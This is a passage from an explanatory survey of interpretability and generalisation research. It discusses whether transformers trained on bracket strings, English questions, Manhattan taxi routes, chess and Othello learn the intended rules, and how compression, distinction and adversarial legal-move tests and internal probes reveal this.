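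This surprising result depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on the wrongly nested strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on the unfamiliar ones. When the group classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as a genuine prediction requires, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. The heads used for prediction therefore seem to help the nesting rule more often than they hinder it.

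Ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ablated these heads and tested only ordinary strings could easily conclude that they did not matter. The group suggests that the models have backup mechanisms that work on ordinary strings and become unreliable on others.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that two-layer transformers can follow the nesting rule for several types of bracket with many different attention patterns, including equal attention weights. Adding a matched pair of brackets to a string does not change what may follow, so the model only needs the effects of the two brackets to cancel. In their experiments, models with at least 97% accuracy often had attention patterns that did not resemble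 the textbook method, which finds the last unclosed bracket. This may be why about a third of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had no hierarchical head.

### The same test with English questions

The group repeated the experiment on a task from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). A model has to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer: move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause.

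The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions and the held-out test had no sentences that distinguish the rules in this way.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that training data from another task can determine which rule a model learns. Their models also learned to copy statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle of the main clause, like the one in the unicorn sentence above, none of 50 runs learned the main-auxiliary rule. When all of them had one, most runs learned it. Every model scored 100% on the held-out test in both cases.

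With mixed data, the runs that stabilised ended at either 0% or 100% on the separating sentences. Others swung back and forth during training, although their held-out accuracy stayed steady. Models memorised the sentence structures of the copied statements when there were fewer than five, and reliably settled on a general rule when there were at least 50.

The bracket group analysed 79 models with perfect held-out accuracy, all trained by the same procedure and differing essentially only in their random seeds. The group looked for an attention head in the first three of the six layers that put more than 20% of its weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Such a head was present in 59 of the models, and 76% of those 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary in the separating sentences. Of all the models that mostly moved the main auxiliary in those sentences, 85% had such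 a head.

Knowing whether a model has the head only slightly improves predictions of which rule it favours. The percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main-auxiliary rule, so predicting that rule for every model would be right about 67% of the time. Using the head raises this to about 72%. The head does provide some information, since only about 8 of the 20 models without one favoured that rule.

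Ablation gave a different result here than in the bracket task. Disabling these heads changed average accuracy on the separating sentences by less than one percentage point and left held-out accuracy at 100%. The heads were a sign of which rule a model had learned, but the models did not seem to need them.

A model may also contain the rule it does not follow. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes a search for smaller networks inside a transformer trained on this task, made by switching off attention heads and leaving all other weights unchanged. One partly trained model got 30% of the separating sentences right. Switching off one set of heads raised this to 100%. Switching off a different set lowered it to 0%, though the model still answered every ordinary sentence correctly. The method failed on networks with random weights, so selecting heads did not create the rules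 by itself.

During training, the full model moved towards the main-auxiliary rule, but the smaller network for the first-auxiliary rule remained inside it. A model can therefore pass a test on sentences that separate the two rules and still contain the shortcut. When 10,000 separating examples were added to the 100,000 training examples, a search over 128 settings of the method could not find the shortcut, so the added examples seem to have stopped it from forming. Adding such examples is a simple remedy for a developer who knows that two rules fit the data.

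### Whether prediction needs a causal explanation

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* that an account of a network's internals can be useful if it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even if the patterns it describes do not cause that behaviour. They compare such patterns to blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors used to anticipate disease before they understood all the biology.

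Causal evidence can also be ambiguous. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron certainly makes the model choose a masculine word, but it might be responding to either doctors or men. No experiment on similar data can show which, because both interpretations fit all the available examples, just as different rules can fit all of a network's training data.

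To use the bracket predictor, a developer needs many trained models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known. Finding the hierarchical heads also requires a candidate rule, because someone has to define a violation before looking for heads that track it. Anyone who knows both rules can instead run the string )( through the model, which is more direct and takes less work than inspecting its attention. Internal evidence is most useful when testers cannot produce inputs that distinguish the rules, but then they usually cannot label the models the predictor needs either.

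A correlation found in one kind of model may also fail in another. The bracket predictor's score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when only the combination of depth and weight decay was new, and a different architecture is a much bigger change. Chou and colleagues offer some evidence that other correlations carry over better. They measured the geometry of the points that represent each class inside image classifiers. Using networks of five architectures, they found which measurements predicted poor performance on new classes. They then applied those measurements to 20 architectures, each with two published sets of weights. Where the older weights scored higher on the measurements, they also did better on new data, although the newer weights had higher accuracy on the original task. However, for each new task they trained a new final layer on the network's existing features, so the measurements predict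 how reusable those features are, not which of two rules a finished network follows.

Descriptions of attention can also become inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs. For *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on 20 types of brackets nested up to ten deep, then reduced the vectors that determine attention to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model's answers nearly matched the original's on familiar bracket patterns but differed considerably on new ones, which the original handled almost perfectly. Another simplified version, which put all the attention on a single position, was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. It therefore would not have shown some of the original's errors, much as the automaton for grammar 4 did not show its network's failure on long strings.

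Causal methods can also help with prediction, and internal features with known causal effects have helped to predict language models' errors on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) identifies a circuit for each class, meaning the connections that an image classifier relies on for that class. It scores each network by the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different kinds of images, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 networks of four architectures, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style of image. The best of three methods that compare only the networks' activations reached 0.58.

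Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their ranking approaches the true one as they sample more kinds of images. The proof assumes that networks with higher accuracy on unfamiliar images always have higher scores. They support this assumption mainly with the correlation across their trained networks. Their method, like the hierarchical heads, therefore still depends on a pattern found in one group of models holding for a new model.

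## Taxi routes in Manhattan: testing whether a model keeps track of states

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on driving directions through Manhattan, without giving them the street map, then tested whether the models' outputs fit the real streets. The map is a far larger rule to learn than nested parentheses. The states and transitions that a model's outputs imply are often called its world model, and here they should match the map.

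The test grew out of the disc-dropping game described earlier, called cumulative Connect-4. A model that predicted exactly the legal next moves in every position would have recovered the whole game, but the program that ignores the board is almost always right without having recovered any of it.

It does so well because different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. In one example from Vafa and colleagues, two boards have the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is legal on only one of them has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

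### Telling two states apart

Let $L(q)$ be the set of legal continuations from state $q$. The Myhill–Nerode interior of two states is the set of continuations legal from both. The Myhill–Nerode boundary $B(q_1,q_2)$ is the set of continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last move.

In a small example, two one-way avenues run south, and three one-way streets run east from the left avenue to the right one, making six intersections. A taxi can go east (E) or south (S) from either the top left or the middle left intersection. The interior of these two states is E, S, ES and SE. The boundary is SS, ESS and SES, because each is legal from the top left but runs off the map from the middle left. SSE is not in the boundary because its first two moves, SS, already separate the two states.

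Vafa and colleagues base two tests on this idea. The compression test takes two routes that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. On the small map, ES and SE both lead from the top left to the middle right, where the only legal continuation is S. A model fails if it allows SS after only one of these routes. If it allows SS after both, it passes even though the second S is illegal, because the test measures consistency rather than correctness.

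The distinction test takes routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ that end in different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $M(s)$ be the continuations that the model allows after route $s$, and $B_M(s_1,s_2)$ the boundary computed from those sets. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B(q_1,q_2) \cap (M(s_1)\setminus M(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_M(s_1,s_2) \cap (L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_M(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

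Recall is the share of real differences between the states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Suppose one ride starts at the top left and another at the middle left, and a model handles every continuation correctly except in three cells of this table:

| Continuation | Legal from top left | Legal from middle left | Model allows from top left | Model allows from middle left |
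|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | yes | no | yes | no |
| ESS | yes | no | yes | yes (wrong) |
| SES | yes | no | yes | yes (wrong) |
| EE | no | no | yes (wrong) | no |

The true boundary has three continuations, and the model separates the states on only one of them, SS, so recall is 1/3. The model's boundary contains SS and EE, but only SS is in the true boundary, so precision is 1/2. The program that ignores the Connect-4 board has a recall of 0 for every pair of boards, because it allows the same continuations from every board.

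The compression score uses the precision formula with $q_1 = q_2$. No continuation can be both legal and illegal from the same state, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

### Routes through Manhattan

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route in the data lists an origin, a destination, a series of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, and an end marker. The end marker is legal only at the destination, so a state consists of the current intersection and the destination. This gives about 21 million states.

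Vafa and colleagues generated routes in three ways and trained a separate transformer on each set:

- Shortest paths connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. There were 2.9 million of them, and the model had 89 million weights.
- Noisy shortest paths do the same after adding random delays to the streets, as traffic would. There were 31 million, and the model had 1.5 billion weights.
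- Random walks start anywhere and turn at random. There were 91 million, and the model again had 1.5 billion weights.

No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data. On new pairs, 96 to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible.

Two existing tests also gave good results. The models' top prediction was a legal move almost every time, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the last layer. The new tests gave much lower scores:

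| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

(The figures of 100% are rounded. No model was perfect.)

The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly but treats two routes to the same state differently in half of the cases. In automaton-extraction terms, it has too many states. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move, the model treated such routes alike in every case (a compression score of 100%), so these failures appear only in longer continuations.

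The amount of training data does not explain why random walks gave the best model. The noisy-shortest-paths model went through its data five times and processed about 8.4 billion tokens, while the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion. The MIT news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* suggests that random data may help because they show a wider variety of next steps.

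### Reconstructed maps and detours

To show what the scores mean, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and had the model generate a route for each. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and follows each route along real streets for as long as it can. When a move matches no real street, the algorithm adds the new street that lets the route continue longest. It also limits the length of new streets and the number that leave each intersection.

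The map from the random-walk model has streets labeled northwest that run east, and others that would have to pass over existing streets. A control map was made from correct routes, after changing the direction of one randomly chosen move in as many routes as the transformer had got wrong. This map looked much more like Manhattan.

The control rules out isolated errors as the explanation, but the model could still have the right map and lose track of its position. It would then continue from the wrong intersection, and the algorithm might need to add several nonexistent streets to fit the directions that follow.

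Next, they tested whether the models could handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with the legal move it ranked lowest. They always left a way to reach the destination within the length limit.

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
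| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

In the second column, a 1% chance of a detour at each move puts at least one detour into roughly 32% of rides, because a route in the shortest-paths data has about 38 moves. The share of valid routes fell by 33 percentage points (standard error about five), so a single detour seems to have been enough to make almost any route invalid.

The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half of its moves were replaced with the lowest-ranked ones, and 97% of the time when the replacements were chosen at random. MIT's statement that detours caused all the navigation models to fail is too strong for this model.

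An incorrect map may not matter to someone who needs only routes like those in the test and will never deviate from them. But the models also did worse when the trips changed, even without detours. For the reconstructed maps, Vafa and colleagues drew origins and destinations from the whole map instead of following the training distribution, and the share of valid routes fell from above 95% to between 65 and 80%.

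### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also applied the tests to general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Here, a state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either.

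GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, which solved 98% of the puzzles. A model failed on a pair of descriptions if its answers conflicted on any of five further statements. If conflicts were independent, GPT-4's score would mean conflicting answers on about 27% of statements. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not describe current systems.

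### How the threshold affects the scores

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so the tests need a minimum probability below which a move counts as rejected. The results above use 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which proposes a test without such a threshold, calls these parameters sensitive. The scores for the random-walk model support this:

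| Minimum probability | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

(These come from smaller samples, so the compression score at 1% differs slightly from the earlier 0.50.)

With a very low threshold, the model appears to allow nearly everything, so it is consistent but no longer distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model has an incoherent world model at every threshold. No setting gives a perfect result, but the size of the failure varies a lot. The random-walk model looks much better at a threshold of 0.01% than it does from its headline score of 0.50.

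The compression test is also very strict. There are too many continuations to compare them all, so the researchers sample 30 after the first route and check each of their tokens after the second. The pair fails if any token falls below the threshold. If each continuation had 60 tokens, all 1,800 would have to pass. A model with an independent 1 in 2,600 chance of failing on each token would score about 0.50.

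Low distinction recall has another possible cause in the models trained on shortest paths. Many legal turns never lie on a shortest route, so a model that had the whole map and always planned efficiently would give them almost no probability, and the test would count them as rejected. Low compression is stronger evidence against these models, because a good planner should continue the same way from the same intersection, however it got there.

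These tests require a known automaton, because the researchers need to know which routes lead to the same state and, for the distinction test, which continuations are legal. They name this as the main limitation of their work. The compression test requires less knowledge, since a tester who knows only that two histories are equivalent can still compare what the model does after each.

### An accurate map inside the random-walk model

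Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal vectors of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the model's vectors over many visits. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the model's current vector, and this method was correct 99.7% of the time in the best layer.

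They also tested whether the model uses this information. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the vector to replace the current intersection with another neighbour of the destination, from which a different move was needed. The model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the edit used a random intersection.

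The vectors also contain information about the streets. Probes trained to predict where each move leads were right for 89% of legal moves at intersections they hadn't been trained on. So the model has a largely accurate map, although the map reconstructed from its routes looks wrong.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most illegal moves to errors about the taxi's position. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns in its vectors. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and another intersection's pattern can interfere. The model may then choose a move that would be legal at the other intersection. Positions with at least 60 moves made and at least 20 left make up 0.1% of positions in the training distribution. They made up 5.4% of positions on test rides like those used to reconstruct the maps,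 yet 57% of the rides that left the streets did so at these positions.

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so a model that confuses two of them will often still choose a legal next move. A test that checks only the next move will miss these errors, just as it misses the difference between two Connect-4 boards with the same legal moves.

These results change what a failed compression test means. In 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed, the vectors at the end of both routes always pointed to the correct shared intersection. The trouble came later, during the continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the two routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell steeply:

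| Moves to the destination | Compression precision | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

The median trip in the training distribution starts nine moves from its destination, and the model passes almost every time at that distance. The low overall score therefore comes mostly from unusually long trips.

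Supplying the correct position clearly helps the model but leaves many failures. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. The remaining failures occur either because the edit was imperfect or because something besides lost position also goes wrong.

The two studies are compatible. Vafa and colleagues showed that the routes the model allows do not match the real map, and this holds whatever the model represents internally. But their tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks a correct map from one that has a correct map and uses it unreliably. The difference matters for repairing the model, because Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more rides that are long and still far from their destination, which would make less sense if the model had no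 correct map.

For the two models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence is consistent with the poor scores. The nearest-average method reached 90% accuracy for only 13% and 17% of intersections, and the street probes were right for 24% and 12% of moves.

This seems to conflict with the probe accuracies of 91 and 92% in the original study. In a separate experiment on the shortest-paths model, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe could read the position with 92% accuracy, against 54% for the averages. Yet edits based on the probe moved the taxi successfully in only 20.5% of cases, against 35.5% for edits based on the averages. A probe can therefore find information about a state even when that information has little influence on what the model does.

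A high compression score can also be misleading. Beckmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.40 early in a smaller model's training, when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets. The model often allowed the same wrong continuations after both routes, like the toy model that allows SS after both ES and SE.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

Ordinary training optimizes a transformer only to predict the next token, which doesn't directly encourage it to represent two routes to the same intersection in the same way. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second objective. A small extra network receives the transformer's final vector and the next token, and is trained to predict the transformer's next vector. This pushes the vectors to behave like the states of a DFA. The extra network is not needed after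 training.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, each vector contains everything in the history that matters for the future. It may also contain other information, so the theorem does not guarantee that two routes to the same intersection produce the same vector.

They trained models on the random-walk routes and compared several objectives:

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
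|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Next several tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next vector | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

These models were trained on six passes through the data instead of one, and the evaluation differed in other ways, so the scores are not directly comparable with the original 0.50. Predicting several tokens improved detour handling just as much but did not change compression. It also made the vectors nearly as compact as next-vector prediction did, so compact vectors do not ensure that a model treats equivalent routes alike.

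The improvement in compression may be smaller than it appears in the table. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the released models with the original benchmark's code, the compression score was 0.556 with next-vector prediction and 0.523 with ordinary training. On the harder detours, which force the lowest-ranked legal move, the success rates were 78.5% and 77.5%, respectively.

A similar method did little for models trained on shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to match their own later vectors. The average similarity between vectors for two routes to the same state rose from 0.69 to 0.85, but compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%. Without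 detours, more than 99% of routes were valid under every objective, so that measure would not have shown how little the models had improved. On this benchmark, the choice of training routes has mattered much more than the choice of objective.

Whether a model sees intermediate states during training can also matter. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which some transitions follow from others by a general rule, such as "a step right undoes a step left". They left some of these transitions out of training. Models that saw every intermediate state learned the transitions they were shown but did no better than chance on the missing ones. When the intermediate states were hidden from the input, the models had to combine several moves themselves, and their accuracy on the missing transitions averaged 96% for three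 kinds of rule.

The taxi data already hide the intermediate intersections, which may be one reason the random-walk model developed such a good map. But even with hidden states, no model in the artificial worlds learned that repeating one action three, four or five times leads back to the start. Accuracy also fell from 95% to 49% when a missing transition depended on another that the model had to infer first, although training on longer sequences of moves brought it back to 95%.

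## Chess and Othello: searching for legal games that force an illegal move

The tests on taxi routes compare what a model allows after different histories, so they need a probability threshold and a complete automaton. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) use a simpler test for chess models, in which an opponent plays only legal moves and tries to reach a position where the model makes an illegal one.

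They call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal next moves after a sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ is the model's move, soundness means that

$$m(s) \in W(s) \quad \text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

A model can be sound without having learned the whole rule. For example, if parentheses may be nested to any depth, a model that only adds opening parentheses is sound because it never makes an illegal move, even though it never closes them. Given Gold's result on learning from valid examples, Balogh and Jelasity settle for soundness, a weaker property that is at least achievable in theory.

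Soundness also depends on how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities. In the main experiments, the model always plays its most probable move, so it can give an illegal move a probability of 10% and still be sound, as long as some legal move always ranks higher.

### How the adversary chooses its moves

The adversary plays white and the model plays black. On each turn, the adversary tries out every legal move and looks up the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply. It then plays the move for which that probability is highest. In an invented position with three legal moves, it might find these values:

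| White's move | Model's most probable legal reply | Model's most probable illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% |
| B | 45% | 30% |
| C | 35% | 40% |

The adversary plays C and wins at once, because the model's top reply is now illegal. If only A and B were available, the adversary would play B and the game would continue. The adversary also wins if the model predicts that the game is over when it isn't. Every earlier move was legal, so any chess program can confirm the result.

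Balogh and Jelasity compare this adversary with four others. One plays random legal moves, one plays the legal move that the model ranks highest, and one plays the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as the harder detours in the taxi experiments did. The fourth uses a probe to decode the board from the model's internal vector, then plays the move that makes the decoded board least accurate.

They trained 24 transformers with 86 million weights each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess engine Stockfish against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

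The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the legal next tokens, so it learns directly which moves are allowed. The other two add a linear probe to these objectives and train it jointly with the model to predict the board state.

### Similar test scores, different failure rates

On unseen games, the models trained on the three largest datasets made between 99.75% and 99.98% legal moves. With next-token prediction, the model trained on 10 million random games scored 99.86% and the one trained on human games scored 99.85%. Each adversary then played 1,000 games against each model, starting from different ten-move openings in the training data. For the human-game model, Balogh and Jelasity also tried starting positions reached by 60 random legal moves. The adversaries won these shares of the games:

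| Adversary's choice of move | Random-game model | Human-game model, familiar openings | Human-game model, 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes an illegal reply most probable | 97% | 39% | 86% |
| random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| model's lowest-ranked legal move | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| misleads the probe | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| model's highest-ranked legal move | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The 97% in the first row includes two kinds of error. The model played an illegal move in about 45% of games and wrongly predicted the end of the game in about 50%. A false ending also breaks the rules, and the model's training data does not explain it, because none of the random games ended by resignation or agreement.

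The result does not depend much on the set-up. The adversary won 96% of games when the model sampled from its four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, and 98% against a model with the newer LLaMA design. Increasing the training data from 500,000 to 10 million random games hardly changed the adversary's success rate, but it did help the model last longer. The average contest grew from 21 to 52 moves after the opening.

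### Why the human-game model looked sounder

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on human games concentrates its probability on a few good moves and so keeps the game close to positions it has seen. Results from random starting positions support this. The strongest adversary's success rate rose from 39% to 67% when games started with 20 random moves, to 79% with 40 and to 86% with 60.

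Game length probably affects the success rates too. Against random moves, the human-game model's games lasted 50 moves on average, compared with 107 for the random-game model. The human-game model made an illegal move in only 11% of its games, so most must have ended legally, presumably because it checkmated its weak opponent. A model that wins quickly has fewer chances to make an illegal move, so the success rates do not show which model makes more mistakes per move.

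Some of the human-game model's failures also reflect its training data. When the adversary played the model's highest-ranked moves, the model predicted a false ending in 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, often because a player resigns. The model may therefore be accurately predicting when people stop playing, even though an early ending counts as an error under the rules of chess.

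### Games longer than the training games

Many models, especially those trained to predict all legal tokens, become extremely unreliable once a game passes 150 moves, the longest length in their training data, which makes some of the success rates misleading. Random play beat one such model, trained on 10 million random games, in 87% of games. Illegal moves and false endings, as Balogh and Jelasity count them, account for only about 12%, so most of the other failures probably result from this unreliability past 150 moves. Before that point, the model was harder to beat than its next-token counterpart, lasting an average of 81 moves against the strongest adversary instead of 52.

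Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models do not rely on an abstract board that is independent of game length. But the way the network encodes position could also explain the collapse. These transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the input, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game. The collapse could therefore happen even in a model that handled every shorter game perfectly. The LLaMA models encode position differently, and some of them continued to make legal moves beyond move 150, though they too showed a bias toward that length.

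The failure affects users whatever its cause, but failures within the training length are better evidence of whether the model has learned how chess pieces move. Most of the strongest adversary's games against the random-game model ended well within that length.

### A board that probes can read

A legal-move test examines only a model's outputs. Other researchers have looked inside models, mostly Othello models, for a representation of the board. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs placed long before.

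In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random Othello games, giving it only the list of moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a second model trained on about 112,000 games by human players. Memorised games cannot explain the first model's low error rate, because it rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible.

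They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board from other information in the network.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board this way even in a model with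 one layer.

A model may not use the board that probes find to choose its moves, so Li and colleagues tested this by editing the board. They changed the internal vectors until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours". These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the board that the probes find.

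### Many local rules instead of one procedure

A model can use a board and still compute it piecemeal. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found many small rules that each cover only part of the board. For example, if B4 and C4 are occupied when a player moves to A4, one rule shifts the model's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour. The rule ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

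Other neurons respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Individual neurons in three of the layers identified 75% of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. Some neurons mainly track the move number, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the model is a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact procedure.

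Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for neurons that follow rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. For squares outside the centre, disabling the neurons for one pattern cut the probability of the matching move to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.8% of cases. So the neurons do what the trees describe, but the model usually has other ways to find the move.

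Readers who commented on Lin and colleagues' report argued that a collection of local rules need not count as a brittle rule. An eight-layer transformer cannot update the board move by move through a 60-move game, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves also runs a long series of local tests. If the local rules together gave the right answer in every case, the model would follow the intended rule exactly, even if its mechanism were untidy.

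The tests by Vafa and colleagues suggest that the model trained on random games comes close to this. It scored 0.98 for compression (treating histories that reach the same board alike), 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 respectively. With a 10% chance of a random detour at each move, only 5% of the championship model's games remained valid, compared with 97% for the other model.

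These figures do not show whether human games or the small dataset caused the failure, because the random dataset was also about 180 times larger.

The board representation has weak points even in models trained on random games. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of an Othello game, the model often identifies the legal moves before the layer where its representation of the full board becomes correct. It may be using simpler shortcuts, since most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves. But editing the board representation in late positions still changed the model's predictions as expected, so it seems to use both the shortcuts and the board representation.

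Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes read squares less accurately when those squares do not affect the legal next moves. Training on the next move does not directly teach the model to represent such squares. The model still learns them to some extent because they matter for later moves and it uses the same weights throughout the game. A mistake about one of these squares will not affect the next move, but may produce an illegal one later.

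Choosing only the top move can also hide errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that an Othello model trained on random games assigned to illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58. Sampling from the model's probabilities would therefore produce an illegal move at move 58 about once in 14 attempts.

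### Whether chess models use the board

In chess, the evidence conflicts. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model with 50 million weights on the same collection of 16 million Lichess games. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Karvonen then edited the model's internal board to erase a piece it was about to move, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The share of the model's moves that were legal with that piece missing rose from 40.5% without the edit to 92.0% with it.

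Only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the real board. So at least 6.6% were legal on the edited board but not on the real one, such as a move onto the missing piece's square. The edit therefore probably did more than stop the model from choosing one particular piece.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board found by the probe has no causal role in choosing moves. They give several reasons:

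- The adversary that misleads the probe was weak, even though it did make the probe's reading much worse.
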